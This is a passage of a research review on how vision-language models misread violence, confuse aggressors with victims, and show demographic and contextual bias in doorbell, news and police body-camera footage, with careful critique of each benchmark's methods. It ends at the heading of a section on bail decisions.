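Both results can be true. The forced-choice analysis averaged over ten scenarios and both genders, so a bias that affected mainly Black men in a few scenarios could disappear in the average. The sample was also so small that, if half the answers were "criminal" and all were independent, the racial groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Stories also leave more room for bias than a choice between two labels, since the model has to invent a past, a motive and perhaps a weapon.

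The evidence from the stories has its own weaknesses. A request for a backstory invites invention, and the researchers pooled the text from all six prompts before comparing words. For each picture, they looked for words that a model used at least three times, and about 1.5 times as often as it did for the other three people. They didn't test these differences for significance, and with only 18 responses per picture from each model, some would arise by chance. All four models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would invent a gun.

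### Simple scenes and reversed roles

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested role assignment with pictures that do have a correct answer. Each of the 192 generated images shows a person in red and a person in blue, with one acting on the other, such as by pushing, feeding or carrying them. Eight recent open models identified the person performing the action in 92–100% of the images.

Chasing was the main exception. InternVL3.5-8B picked the right person in only one of 16 chasing images, while guessing would have been right in about eight. A still image makes it hard to tell who is chasing whom, but ambiguity alone would not explain such a consistent error. The model may have used a misleading cue, such as who was in front.

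Some models did worse when they had to check a sentence against a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the right person in 99% of the images and could tell who was acting in the Japanese test sentences. But it was right only 63% of the time about whether those sentences matched the pictures, even when the sentence named the actor first. A model could therefore mark as correct a written report that reverses two people's roles, even if it names the right person when asked directly. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B made almost no such errors.

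Models make more mistakes when the roles are unusual. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, generated 400 scenes that reverse the expected roles, such as a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. Of these scenes, 22% reverse institutional power between people. People and models had to choose between a sentence that matched the picture and one with the usual roles. People chose correctly 95% of the time and four leading closed models 81–89% of the time. Eight small open models that answered without reasoning first scored only 33–48%, so they chose the usual version more often than the true one. This is the effect of a language prior, and it could affect a report about a guard who attacks a visitor.

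The small models' descriptions were often better than their choices. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in 38% of cases. When the researchers gave its written description of each picture to stronger models, those models chose correctly 76% of the time. A model with a poor forced-choice score may therefore still get the roles right in a description.

### Aggressors, victims and bystanders

Real fights are harder because people move, overlap and react to each other. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,683 clips from social media and two existing video datasets. The clips average about six seconds, and 2,234 show physical aggression. Annotators recorded the action, the setting, and the clothing of the aggressor, victim and bystanders. A second person checked a sample and disagreed with the original annotator about who attacked whom in fewer than 5% of cases.

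The researchers used these annotations to produce 15,004 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options each. Many of the wrong options swap the aggressor and victim or replace one of them with a bystander, so a model can't succeed just by recognising who is in the clip.

| Level | What the model must identify | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | One fact, such as who the aggressor is | 44.1% |
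| Compound | Two linked facts, such as the action and its victim | 35.5% |
| Detailed | The aggressor, the action and the victim together | 27.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest of the 17 models and model variants, with 47.0% overall, and GPT-5.1 scored 41.3%. Three models that received the questions without the video scored 19–25%. People scored 83.5%, although this figure comes from only 170 answers by 34 participants.

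Frame sampling explains part of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B normally received eight frames per clip. Its score fell to 40.9% with one frame and rose to 51.3% with 16, still far below the human score. Most of the models were small, and GPT-5.1 was the only closed one, so the results are better evidence about models that a company might run on its own hardware than about the leading models of late 2026.

Some clips came with one question about the aggressor and another about the victim. Averaged across models, the answers to these pairs of questions were:

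- both right in 22% of cases;
- right only about the aggressor in 28%;
- right only about the victim in 19%;
- both wrong in 31%.

In another type of question, the models had to identify the role of a person described by clothing. They misidentified 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. In a written account, either error would present an innocent person as a suspect.

Baker and colleagues suggest that models treat visual prominence, closeness to the action or involvement in it as evidence of aggression. For example, a victim who stumbles across the middle of the frame may attract more attention than the person who pushed them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how prominent each person was. A test could crop the video to put a person in the centre and check whether models become more likely to label that person an aggressor.

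### Aggression where there is none

Baker and colleagues also asked four of the stronger models to say in their own words whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Model | Clips with aggression | Clips without aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 40.9% |
| InternVL3-9B | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.2% | 60.9% |
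| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.0% | 65.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B found the most aggression, but it also objected to the behaviour in 59% of the clips that showed none. These false alarms matter most where violence is rare. If a camera recorded 10,000 clips and 100 of them showed aggression, then at these rates the model would flag about 90 of the 100 aggressive clips and about 5,850 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

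"Socially inappropriate" is broader than "aggressive", so some of these false alarms may be reasonable objections to rude or reckless behaviour. The format also mattered, as the models did better on multiple-choice questions about clips without aggression (51.0%) than about clips with it (37.7%). Asking a model to judge someone's behaviour may therefore produce more accusations than asking it what happened and allowing "no aggressive action" as an answer.

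### Making the model work through the roles

To reduce role errors, Baker and colleagues added a set of instructions called a role graph to each question. The model must work through five steps without writing them out:

1. List everyone in the video by their clothing.
2. Decide whether each person is in physical contact with someone else.
3. For each person in contact, decide whether they are initiating or receiving the aggressive act.
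4. Label the initiator the aggressor, the receiver the victim and anyone without contact a bystander.
5. Use the movements of the aggressor and victim to name the action.

With the instructions, average accuracy across six models rose from 42.5% to 45.3%. Ovis2.5-9B gained the most, from 43.2% to 50.3%, while GPT-5.1 lost 0.8 points. The gains were largest on detailed questions, where Ovis rose from 33.1% to 43.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 11 points on detailed questions but lost almost five on basic ones.

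The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 39.4%, compared with 47.0% for the ordinary version. Abtahi and Maksud also told models to identify the actor in the picture and in the sentence before comparing them, but this helped little and often lowered accuracy. For some models, asking the two questions separately and having a simple program compare the answers worked better.

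The role graph also has a flaw that *A3Bench* is unlikely to reveal, because the benchmark covers only physical aggression. Someone who points a gun from across the street isn't touching anyone, so the rules classify them as a bystander. Someone who pulls an attacker off a victim initiates contact, so the model may label them an aggressor. A version for real incidents would need to cover threats, self-defence and attempts to stop a fight.

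### Do role errors fall more on some groups?

*A3Bench* can't show whether models mistake Black victims for aggressors more often than white victims. Baker and colleagues report no accuracy figures by race. The annotators identified people by clothing and left race, gender and age out of the questions. This keeps the wording from suggesting a stereotype, but the appearance of the people in the video may still affect a model's answers.

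The models were about equally accurate for men and women when identifying aggressors (48.5% and 47.8%) and when assigning a role to a described person (49.1% and 51.1%). But they identified female victims correctly in 51.3% of cases and male victims in only 40.1%.

This could mean that models are less likely to identify men as victims. However, the clips are unmatched. If women appear more often in fights between a man and a woman, the victim may be easier to tell apart from the aggressor than in a fight between two men in dark jackets. A counterfactual audit with matched versions of the same fight could show whether models misreport victims as aggressors more often for some groups than for others.

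### A prompt that adds denials

Detecting violence can be much easier than explaining it. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, asked AI systems whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, most of them from films, online videos and news. One model that processed both picture and sound had an F1 score of 0.968, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged clips that are violent with the share of violent clips that the system flags. The clips were mostly clear-cut, and the question didn't require the system to say who attacked whom.

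The researchers also built systems in which a VLM described each four-second segment of video, other programs detected objects and sounds and transcribed speech, and a language model made the decision from their combined output. Their first prompt listed weapons, fire, vehicles and injuries and told the VLM to report only visible ones. But the VLM ended 91% of its descriptions with a denial such as "No weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries are visible", sometimes just after describing a gun. With a neutral prompt, only 6% of descriptions contained any negation.

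The model seems to have answered the list of things to look for item by item. Its denials that there were weapons are dangerous because a reader may assume that it checked for them and ruled them out. The denials also caused errors in the rest of the system, which compared the model's descriptions with the other programs' observations. If a description denied that there were weapons while another program detected a gunshot, the system recorded a contradiction. It recorded 11,188 contradictions with the first prompt and 16 with the neutral one.

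A loose definition caused a similar problem with speech. When the researchers counted giving orders as a threat, the system labelled 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. Limiting the definition to threats of violence reduced the number to 129. They found both problems while checking the output by hand and corrected them before running the main comparison.

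In that comparison, the simplest way of combining the observations worked about as well as the single model. The researchers listed every observation in time order and had the language model read the whole list at once, which scored 0.967. A version that used tools to search a graph of linked observations scored 0.935. It typically retrieved only about half of the observations for each clip and sometimes stopped before reaching the violent part. This graph made it easier to miss part of the evidence, whereas the role graph in *A3Bench* improved most models' answers by guiding their reasoning about the whole clip.

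Sound also helped. One human annotator relied on sound or speech in 86% of the clips they thought needed review, and the other in 94%. Removing sound events from the combined list lowered F1 by 0.012 on clips with sound. A gunshot or a scream can reveal an attack that the camera misses, though it may not reveal who is responsible.

### News photographs and an AI judge

*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) tests models on news photographs, which show people in less controlled settings. The researchers built 1,343 image-question pairs from the news feeds of mainstream outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Fox News. They gave the questions to 15 models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for bias, faithfulness to the image and what they call accuracy.

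Average bias scores ranged from 9.5 for Qwen2.5-VL to 19.6 for PaliGemma, where lower is better. Across the models, bias averaged about 21 on questions about occupation and 18 on gender, but only 9 on race. Models with higher faithfulness scores, meaning their answers stayed closer to the image, tended to have somewhat higher bias scores (a correlation of about 0.5 across all 15 models). Phi-4, for example, had the highest faithfulness score, 81.7, but a bias score of 17.1. One possible reason is that a detailed answer contains more statements about the people in the picture, and so more chances to stereotype them.

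The scoring method makes these numbers hard to interpret. "Accuracy" measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so a wrong answer that stays on topic can score well. The scoring instructions also give GPT-4o two definitions of bias without reconciling them. The first is a scale of severity, on which openly bigoted content scores at least 80. The second is the percentage of an answer's opinions that are biased, so one bigoted remark among ten opinions would score 10, or "slight bias".

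Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is biased and may over- or underestimate subtle harms. They say people partly validated it but don't report how often the two agreed. They also ran no significance tests, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Most importantly, a score for "gender" covers questions about gender and doesn't compare answers about men with answers about women, so the benchmark may identify models that stereotype or speculate but doesn't measure demographic bias.

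### Protests, wars and migration

Several tests have used photographs of conflict and disaster, mostly to ask chatbots where the pictures came from. In a test described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. This was a hard test of search as well as vision, because a photograph doesn't usually show who took it.

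The errors can still change who appears responsible for an event. One OpenAI model identified a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco as one hit by shelling in Ukraine, which turned a natural disaster into an attack. The chatbots usually searched using a written description of the picture instead of the picture itself, and "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both events. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because someone in the photograph was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. This is contextual bias, since the shirt is almost no evidence of where the flood happened.

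Grok made similar mistakes with pictures of hunger in Gaza. It identified a July 2025 photograph of a starving child as one taken in Yemen in 2016, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had also identified a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza as one taken in Iraq in 2014. Such answers could lead users to dismiss real evidence of a current crisis as old pictures from another country.

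The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began routinely testing Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT in February 2026 and found 39 major errors in five months. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Grok treated an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real, and both Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated AI videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets as real. Mistakes like these can support false stories about migrants and Muslims. But Full Fact chose claims that were already circulating, so the pattern of errors partly reflects what people post. It also doesn't report how many answers it checked in total, so the error rate is unknown.

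OpenAI pointed out that some prompts in the trial contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. These objections make the trial weak evidence about how well current models interpret images, although people also ask chatbots about links.

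VLMs are also used to label how news images frame a subject such as immigration. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) reports reasonable accuracy against human labels, but finds that the models are highly sensitive to the prompt and rely too much on surface visual features. None of these tests compares matched pictures of different groups, so they can't show whether a model would describe the same protest or border crossing differently if the people looked different.

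With protest images, it is also unclear whose judgement should count as correct. *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (2017) describes a classifier that predates VLMs. The researchers suspected that it had mistaken demonstrators pretending to be wounded for real casualties. They had trained it on people's ratings of how violent each image looked, but the dataset doesn't record who the raters were.

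*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses a classifier to predict how favourably different political groups would view 2,343 images from the same dataset. The images it predicted Republicans and conservatives would view more favourably tended to be those the original raters had found more violent, often with fire or police. It predicted that Democrats and liberals would prefer images of signs and peaceful marches. These predictions concern viewers' preferences and do not show that either group sees more violence in the same picture. Still, a model trained on violence ratings may learn the raters' views, so a benchmark should report who its raters were and how much they disagreed.

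## How do they perform on police and home-security video?

A model's description of doorbell or police footage can lead to a police visit or end up in a case file. In 2024, researchers tested whether three leading models of the time would advise calling the police about real doorbell videos. More recent tests use body-worn video, recorded by cameras that police officers wear, to check whether models report events correctly. These tests are much better evidence about error than about demographic bias, because real footage doesn't come in matched versions that differ only in the person's demographic group.

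### Should someone call the police?

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras posted on the company's Neighbors app in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators recorded the person's gender and skin tone, whether it was night, and what the person did. They labelled 39.4% of the videos as showing an actual or attempted theft or break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the entrance, left straight away or talked to a resident.

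The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video. They introduced the frames as showing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" Each model answered each question three times per video.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Advised calling the police, crime labelled | Advised calling the police, no crime labelled |
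|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 38.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 57.9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 46.6% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures exclude refusals, and GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 2,246 times out of 2,784. With refusals included, it advised calling the police in 2.6% of its responses to videos without a crime. The researchers excluded refusals because a company could probably avoid them by rewording the prompt or asking again.

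Claude's advice barely depended on whether the annotators had seen a crime. The paper reports the difference, about 3.5 percentage points, as statistically significant, but its test seems to count three answers about the same video as independent evidence. In a regression that accounts for the repeated answers, the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening because the person was just standing near the door and looking at some papers. But when asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so for possible mail theft. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, which occurs when a model applies different standards to similar situations or gives advice that conflicts with its own account of the facts. The two answers don't always conflict, because a person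 can sensibly report a suspicion without being sure of a crime. But Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for about four in ten of the innocent visits.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because "unfamiliar" suggests that the resident doesn't know the visitor, which the frames can't show. The labels also involve some guessing, since annotators counted trying to open a house door as an attempted break-in. A resident without a key could therefore appear in the data as a burglar.

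Gemini and Claude gave different types of answer (yes, no or ambiguous) for 65% of the videos, and GPT-4 and Claude did so for 77%. The advice a household gets about the same visitor could depend mainly on which company supplied the model.

### Skin tone, neighbourhood and time of day

To find out what influenced the advice, the researchers fitted a linear regression. It estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a "yes" while holding the other recorded factors constant:

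P(yes) = b₀ + b₁ × night + b₂ × darker skin + b₃ × man + b₄ × share of white residents + …

The remaining terms cover the type of activity and the neighbourhood's median age, income, home price and rate of home ownership. The neighbourhood data come from the US census, based on each camera's approximate location. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

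| Factor | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night instead of day | +47.5* | +37.2* | +33.2* |
| Darker instead of lighter skin | −1.4 | −5.9* | +3.5 |
| Man instead of woman | +8.8 | +6.1 | +0.9 |
| All residents white instead of none | −31.3* | −15.6* | −9.3 |

The last row compares two extremes. If one neighbourhood's share of white residents were ten percentage points higher than another's, the estimated difference would be about three points for GPT-4 and one and a half for Gemini.

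Darker skin did not significantly raise the rate of "yes" answers for any model. It lowered Gemini's, but Gemini also gave ambiguous answers about nine points more often for people with darker skin. The results don't rule out a harmful effect in the other models. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +10 points, which includes a substantial increase.

Darkness had the largest effect common to all three models. The increase of 33 to 48 points for the same type of activity suggests a good deal of contextual bias, although the time of day may be relevant because a visitor at midnight is less usual than one at noon. Home break-ins raised GPT-4's rate of recommending the police by about 60 points compared with someone waiting at the entrance. Claude showed no clear increase for home break-ins and was less likely to recommend the police for vehicle break-ins than for a waiting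 visitor.

### What could explain the neighbourhood effect

The models did not receive the camera's location, so if they treated neighbourhoods differently, they must have responded to something in the frames, such as the buildings, the street or the visitors. They could be biased against places that look poorer or less white. The videos could also differ in ways that the six activity categories don't capture, since camera owners chose what to post and may choose differently in different areas.

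The differences in the models' wording are suggestive at best. GPT-4 mentioned uniforms, handheld devices and high-visibility vests more often in majority-white neighbourhoods. It may have been more likely to treat visitors there as having a legitimate reason to visit, or more of those videos may have shown delivery workers. Gemini's distinctive phrases in other neighbourhoods included "casing the property" and "could contain burglary tools", and Claude's included "lurking near someone". But "house for burglary" was on Gemini's list for majority-white neighbourhoods. The researchers ranked the phrases by how much their frequency differed between neighbourhoods and didn't test the differences for significance.

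Gemini's neighbourhood effect also depends on the statistical adjustments. Before any adjustment, Gemini recommended calling the police in 46.6% of responses for majority-white neighbourhoods and 45.4% elsewhere. When annotators had labelled a crime, the figures were 64.7% and 51.8%. The negative association appears only in the full regression, which includes several neighbourhood traits that tend to vary together. Small changes in such a regression can shift an effect from one trait to another.

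GPT-4's unadjusted rate was 17% in majority-white neighbourhoods and 25% elsewhere, a difference in the same direction as in the regression. But this comparison includes only the 257 videos for which the model gave at least one answer. If its refusals depended on the setting, the videos left in the two groups may not be comparable.

Together, the recorded factors accounted for 37% of the variance in GPT-4's advice, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. Jain and colleagues consider the unexplained part arbitrary, but low figures are common for yes-or-no outcomes, even when the underlying rule is sensible. The models also changed their answer at most 10% of the time when asked again about the same video, so chance explains little of the remaining variation. They were responding fairly consistently to unrecorded details, such as clothing, facial expressions or objects. Racial bias could operate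 through some of those details, and a variable for skin tone would miss it.

The researchers suspect that skin-tone bias didn't appear here because developers have long watched for it, and they warn that auditors may test only for the stereotypes they already expect. All three models have since been superseded, so the percentages are out of date, but the warning still applies to audits of current models.

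### A question for every frame

Police and security companies also have large amounts of CCTV footage to search. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 950 surveillance videos from 13 categories, such as burglary, fighting and road accidents. They sampled one frame a second and asked the models about each frame separately, with questions such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The most reliable model flagged something in just over 66% of the videos and would have cut review time by more than 85%.

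Every question named the video's category, a hint that an operator searching unknown footage wouldn't have. Even so, the model found nothing in about a third of the videos, though some of the events may have happened off camera. A system can also save a lot of time by flagging very little, so the 85% reduction is useful only alongside a count of what the system missed. A single frame can show two people in contact without showing who moved first, so the method is better suited to finding footage than to explaining it.

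### Drawn weapons and handcuffs

Body-worn video presents difficulties that fixed-camera video doesn't. The camera shakes when the officer runs, hands and clothing block the view, and the officer is mostly out of the picture. In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle such footage. Their dataset contains 185 hours of public recordings from police departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia.

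Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a test of 12 models, including versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. Thirty-three students labelled bodycam clips lasting one second, ten seconds and a minute by whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested the models with classification and multiple-choice questions. The best models correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips about 77% of the time, and the worst did so 11% of the time.

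Even the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble detecting a drawn weapon. Average accuracy can hide this weakness because serious events are rare. If officers had a weapon drawn in 2% of clips, a model that never reported one would still be right about weapons in 98% of clips, but it would miss every case relevant to an inquiry.

Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, blames training videos that are staged, clear and well lit. Chung argues that even 95% accuracy would be too low for this work. The right threshold probably depends on the task. False alarms are acceptable in a tool that helps a reviewer find a foot chase, because the reviewer will watch the clip and discard them, but not in a tool that writes the only account anyone reads.

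The named models date from 2025, so the 77% figure probably understates what the leading models of late 2026 can do. Neither the paper's abstract nor Princeton Engineering's account reports results by the race or gender of the people shown.

### Checking each event against the recording

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested newer systems on a harder task. Each system had to write its own record of what happened and who spoke, rather than choose from a list of answers. Their test set, UKBWV-27, contains 27 publicly released recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes.

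The process has four steps.

1. A fixed model divides each recording into chapters, which are the same for every system.
2. The system under test lists the events in each chapter, with start and end times. It also transcribes the speech and labels each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else.
3. GPT-5, which doesn't receive the recording, sorts the events into 16 types, such as Taser use or handcuffing and restraint. It can also revise who acted and who was acted upon, but it can't add or remove events or change their times.
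4. An AI judge from another developer receives the recording and decides whether it supports each event.

The rate of unsupported events is then

U = events the recording does not support ÷ all events the system reports

A system could lower this rate by reporting less, so the researchers also compared the reported events with a reference list. An event counts as a match if it has the same type as an event on the list and their overlap in time is at least 0.3. The overlap is the time the two events share divided by the total time they cover. For example, if the system reports handcuffing from second 10 to second 20 and the list has it from second 14 to second 26, they share 6 of 16 seconds, so the overlap is 0.375 and the event matches. The F1 score, out of 100, is based on these matches.

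| System | Word errors in transcript | Utterances without the correct speaker | Unsupported events | Event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's pipeline | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% | 49.7 |

The leading pipeline uses one small model to describe the frames and another to transcribe the sound, and GPT-5 merges their output. It got nearly all the words right but failed to identify the speaker of 27.7% of the utterances. That figure includes utterances the system missed altogether, so the share it gave to the wrong speaker is somewhat lower. Such a transcript could look accurate but attribute one person's threat to another.

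The 13.6% also includes smaller errors and duplicates, not just invented events. Under the judge's rule, an event counts as unsupported even if the recording is merely too unclear to decide, a detail or the timing is materially wrong, or the system has reported the same event twice. When people reviewed 100 of the reported events, 25 were unsupported under this rule, but only 15 of those had no support for their main claim.

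The same review tested the AI judge against two people, who labelled the events without knowing which system had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with their final labels in 96 cases. It accepted one of the 25 unsupported events, but with so few cases, its true rate of accepting such events could be as high as about one in five.

Even a perfect judge could only compare the account with the recording. A camera on an officer's chest misses whatever happened behind the officer or before the recording started. The researchers stress that the recording can support an event in the account that doesn't match what happened.

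### Why UKBWV-27 is only a pilot

Mustafa and Husain describe the set as a pilot stress test, not a representative sample. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so violent and controversial incidents appear far more often than they do in routine police work. The researchers removed studio footage and any segments with captions or logos, but the remaining footage may still contain broadcasters' edits. The models' training data may also have included the videos or news reports about them, which could make their results look better than they would on unseen footage.

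Two AI models proposed the events in the reference list and two people corrected them, so the people could easily have missed an event that both models overlooked. The researchers didn't measure how often the two people agreed before settling their differences. They ran each system once and gave no confidence intervals for the main results. Their own pipeline beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 2.5 points on F1 and 0.6 points on unsupported events, and they had also used the footage to help design the prompts. The ranking of the top two systems could easily change with a different set of 27 recordings.

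The drop in noisy recordings is larger. On three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, F1 ranged from 37.8 to 49.7 across the four systems. Protests and street fights often sound like this, and it matters who said what in them. All four systems also scored lower on recordings longer than five minutes than on those under two minutes. The exact size of that drop is doubtful, because the scores by length are hard to reconcile with the overall results unless the eight shortest recordings contained most of the events.

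### The officer's words in the description

*BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed captions would reduce omissions, using 359 one-minute clips of police incidents in Chicago. Some of the researchers work for Axon, a company that makes police body cameras. In their system, a VLM summarises the clip using a transcript. A second model uses the details to write follow-up questions, such as whether other officers are present. The VLM processes the clip again to answer them, and a language model combines everything into a longer caption.

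Human reviewers checked each caption's accuracy, the share of its statements that were supported by notes people had made on the clips. Accuracy was 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single pass and 91% for the most accurate version. Completeness, the share of important events that a caption mentioned, rose from 51% in a single pass to 64% in the most complete version.

When a small model without special training wrote the follow-up questions, accuracy fell to 78%, below the single-pass result. In one example, a caption based on follow-up questions had more detail than the original summary but put the scene in the wrong yard and got a house's siding wrong. Asking a model about a detail can lead it to supply one, much as a forced-choice question does.

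The example also shows how an officer's account can enter a description. An officer on the recording says that the "offender" is on the ground, and the single-pass caption describes "a person, identified as the 'offender'". The quotation marks help, but the caption doesn't specify who identified the person, and a later summary could easily drop them. Calling the person an offender is an unsupported inference even if the transcription is perfect. Body-worn video makes this problem more likely because the officer is closest to the microphone and usually narrates the event over the radio.

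Gupta and colleagues found that every VLM they tested misattributed objects. The models also had difficulty distinguishing speech by the officer wearing the camera from speech by someone off screen. In their example, the final caption attributed a torch to the wrong officer. That error is fairly harmless, but attributing a gun to the wrong person would be harmful, and would compound the models' tendency to confuse aggressors with victims, which also appears in ordinary video.

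### Why overall accuracy can't answer the question of bias

A model can have the same overall accuracy whether or not it is equally accurate for Black and white people. Suppose it gets 77% of 1,000 body-camera clips right, matching the best result on EgoPolice, and 800 of the clips show white people and 200 show Black people. It could be right on 77% of the clips for each group, or on 80% of the clips of white people (640) and 65% of those of Black people (130), for the same total of 770.

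Separate accuracy scores for each group would show that gap, but they could still hide a difference in the kind of error. If a model made 23 errors on 100 clips of each group, its accuracy would be 77% for both. But if it mostly overlooked aggression in one group and mostly invented it in the other, only the second group would face a large number of false accusations. An audit of police footage therefore needs each group's rates of false accusations, missed events and wrongly attributed speech, along with the number of clips used to calculate each rate.

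UKBWV-27 can't provide these because its annotators didn't record perceived race, ethnicity, gender or age. They left these traits out because inferring them from footage raises other concerns. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that this protects privacy but leaves unequal effects unmeasured, and they warn against treating the lack of a finding as evidence of fairness. They also cite research that found racial disparities in speech recognition. If a system transcribes some speakers less accurately, its account of an encounter can be biased even if it interprets the picture correctly.

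Adding labels would only partly solve the problem, because the footage depends on whom police decide to stop. If officers stop one group more often at night, the recordings of that group will be darker, and a model will probably make more errors on them. As with unmatched photographs, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model was reacting to race or to the lighting.

Researchers could separate the two by matching real encounters on lighting, location, type of stop and behaviour. Raters could judge the behaviour from blurred clips, so that a person's apparent race wouldn't influence the matching. Researchers could also edit a person's appearance in the same clip, although the edits would have to stay consistent from frame to frame.

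### What police use now

The AI tools that researchers have studied in police body-camera work use only the audio, according to Mustafa and Husain. Two US departments used one such system routinely, though nobody had assessed its accuracy. In a randomised trial, officers finished their reports no faster with a tool that drafts them from the audio.

Language models can help reviewers find certain kinds of police conduct from text alone. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research describes a study of New York police encounters in which language models identified stops with over 80% accuracy. With their help, reviewers could watch a quarter of the usual footage and still find more than half of the undocumented stops that manual audits had identified. Such a tool can't misread a face or a hooded jacket, but it misses any weapon that nobody mentions.

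Princeton Engineering reports that police departments already use specialised products that analyse images to detect facial expressions, body movement and use of force. The EgoPolice researchers tested none of these products. Their use is compatible with Mustafa and Husain's account, since police can buy a product that no researcher has studied. British forces also use KnifeHunter, which matches a photograph of a knife to a catalogue and was developed by Mustafa, Husain and a UK police service. Detecting a movement or matching a knife is a narrower task than describing an encounter, so these examples don't show that police routinely rely on VLM-written accounts.

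Official documents can leave it unclear whether police use AI to describe footage. When the New York City Police Department finalised its policy on body cameras in February 2026, it removed a statement that the cameras do not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) explains that public comments had pointed out the lack of standard definitions for those terms. The change doesn't show that the department uses AI this way, but the policy no longer rules it out.

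In a clearer example, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) worked with the police department in Rochester, New York, to develop the system described in *OmniEye*. It divides recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and gives the frames and sound of each window to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. The model writes a description and a transcript, gives the window an anomaly score, and labels it "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". The system runs entirely on the department's own hardware because privacy and evidence rules restrict where the footage can go.

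The researchers ran the system on a sample of 1,000 recordings from an archive of more than 90,000. Two trained annotators then reviewed 500 of the windows without seeing the system's output. One considered 278 worth reviewing and the other only 59. The first annotator's selection included 56 of the second's 59, so they agreed far more on how to rank the windows than on where to set the cutoff. In a separate discussion, reviewers interested in tactics grouped the same recordings differently from those interested in procedure, which may explain the disagreement. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this disagreement because it would have treated one person's priorities as the correct standard.

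The anomaly score was useful for ranking. The first annotator rated 60% of the 25 highest-scoring windows as high priority, compared with 18% of all 500. The labels were much less reliable as a filter. A reviewer who skipped every "Boring" window would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that the first annotator wanted to review, including 42 of her 90 high-priority ones. Keita and colleagues therefore use the labels only to decide what people should watch first.

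OmniEye is not yet in daily use. The department plans to introduce it in stages, first on archived recordings that reviewers will annotate and then to identify gaps in officers' training. Because the department limits what the researchers can disclose, the paper gives no details of the people in the footage, so readers can't tell whether the low-ranked windows involve some groups more often than others. If they do, misconduct towards those groups would be less likely to reach a human reviewer.

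## What happens when a model judges a person for a court, an employer or a doctor?

A model that recommends denying bail, rejecting an applicant or sending a patient home comes much closer to making the decision than a tool that ranks police footage, which only affects what a reviewer watches first. Researchers have tested models on versions of all three tasks. The models did badly on bail for every group, and in hiring tests they readily chose people by the shape of their faces. On chest X-rays, a model missed disease more often in some groups than in others, and nobody could detect this from its wording.

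### Bail decisions with a mugshot attached

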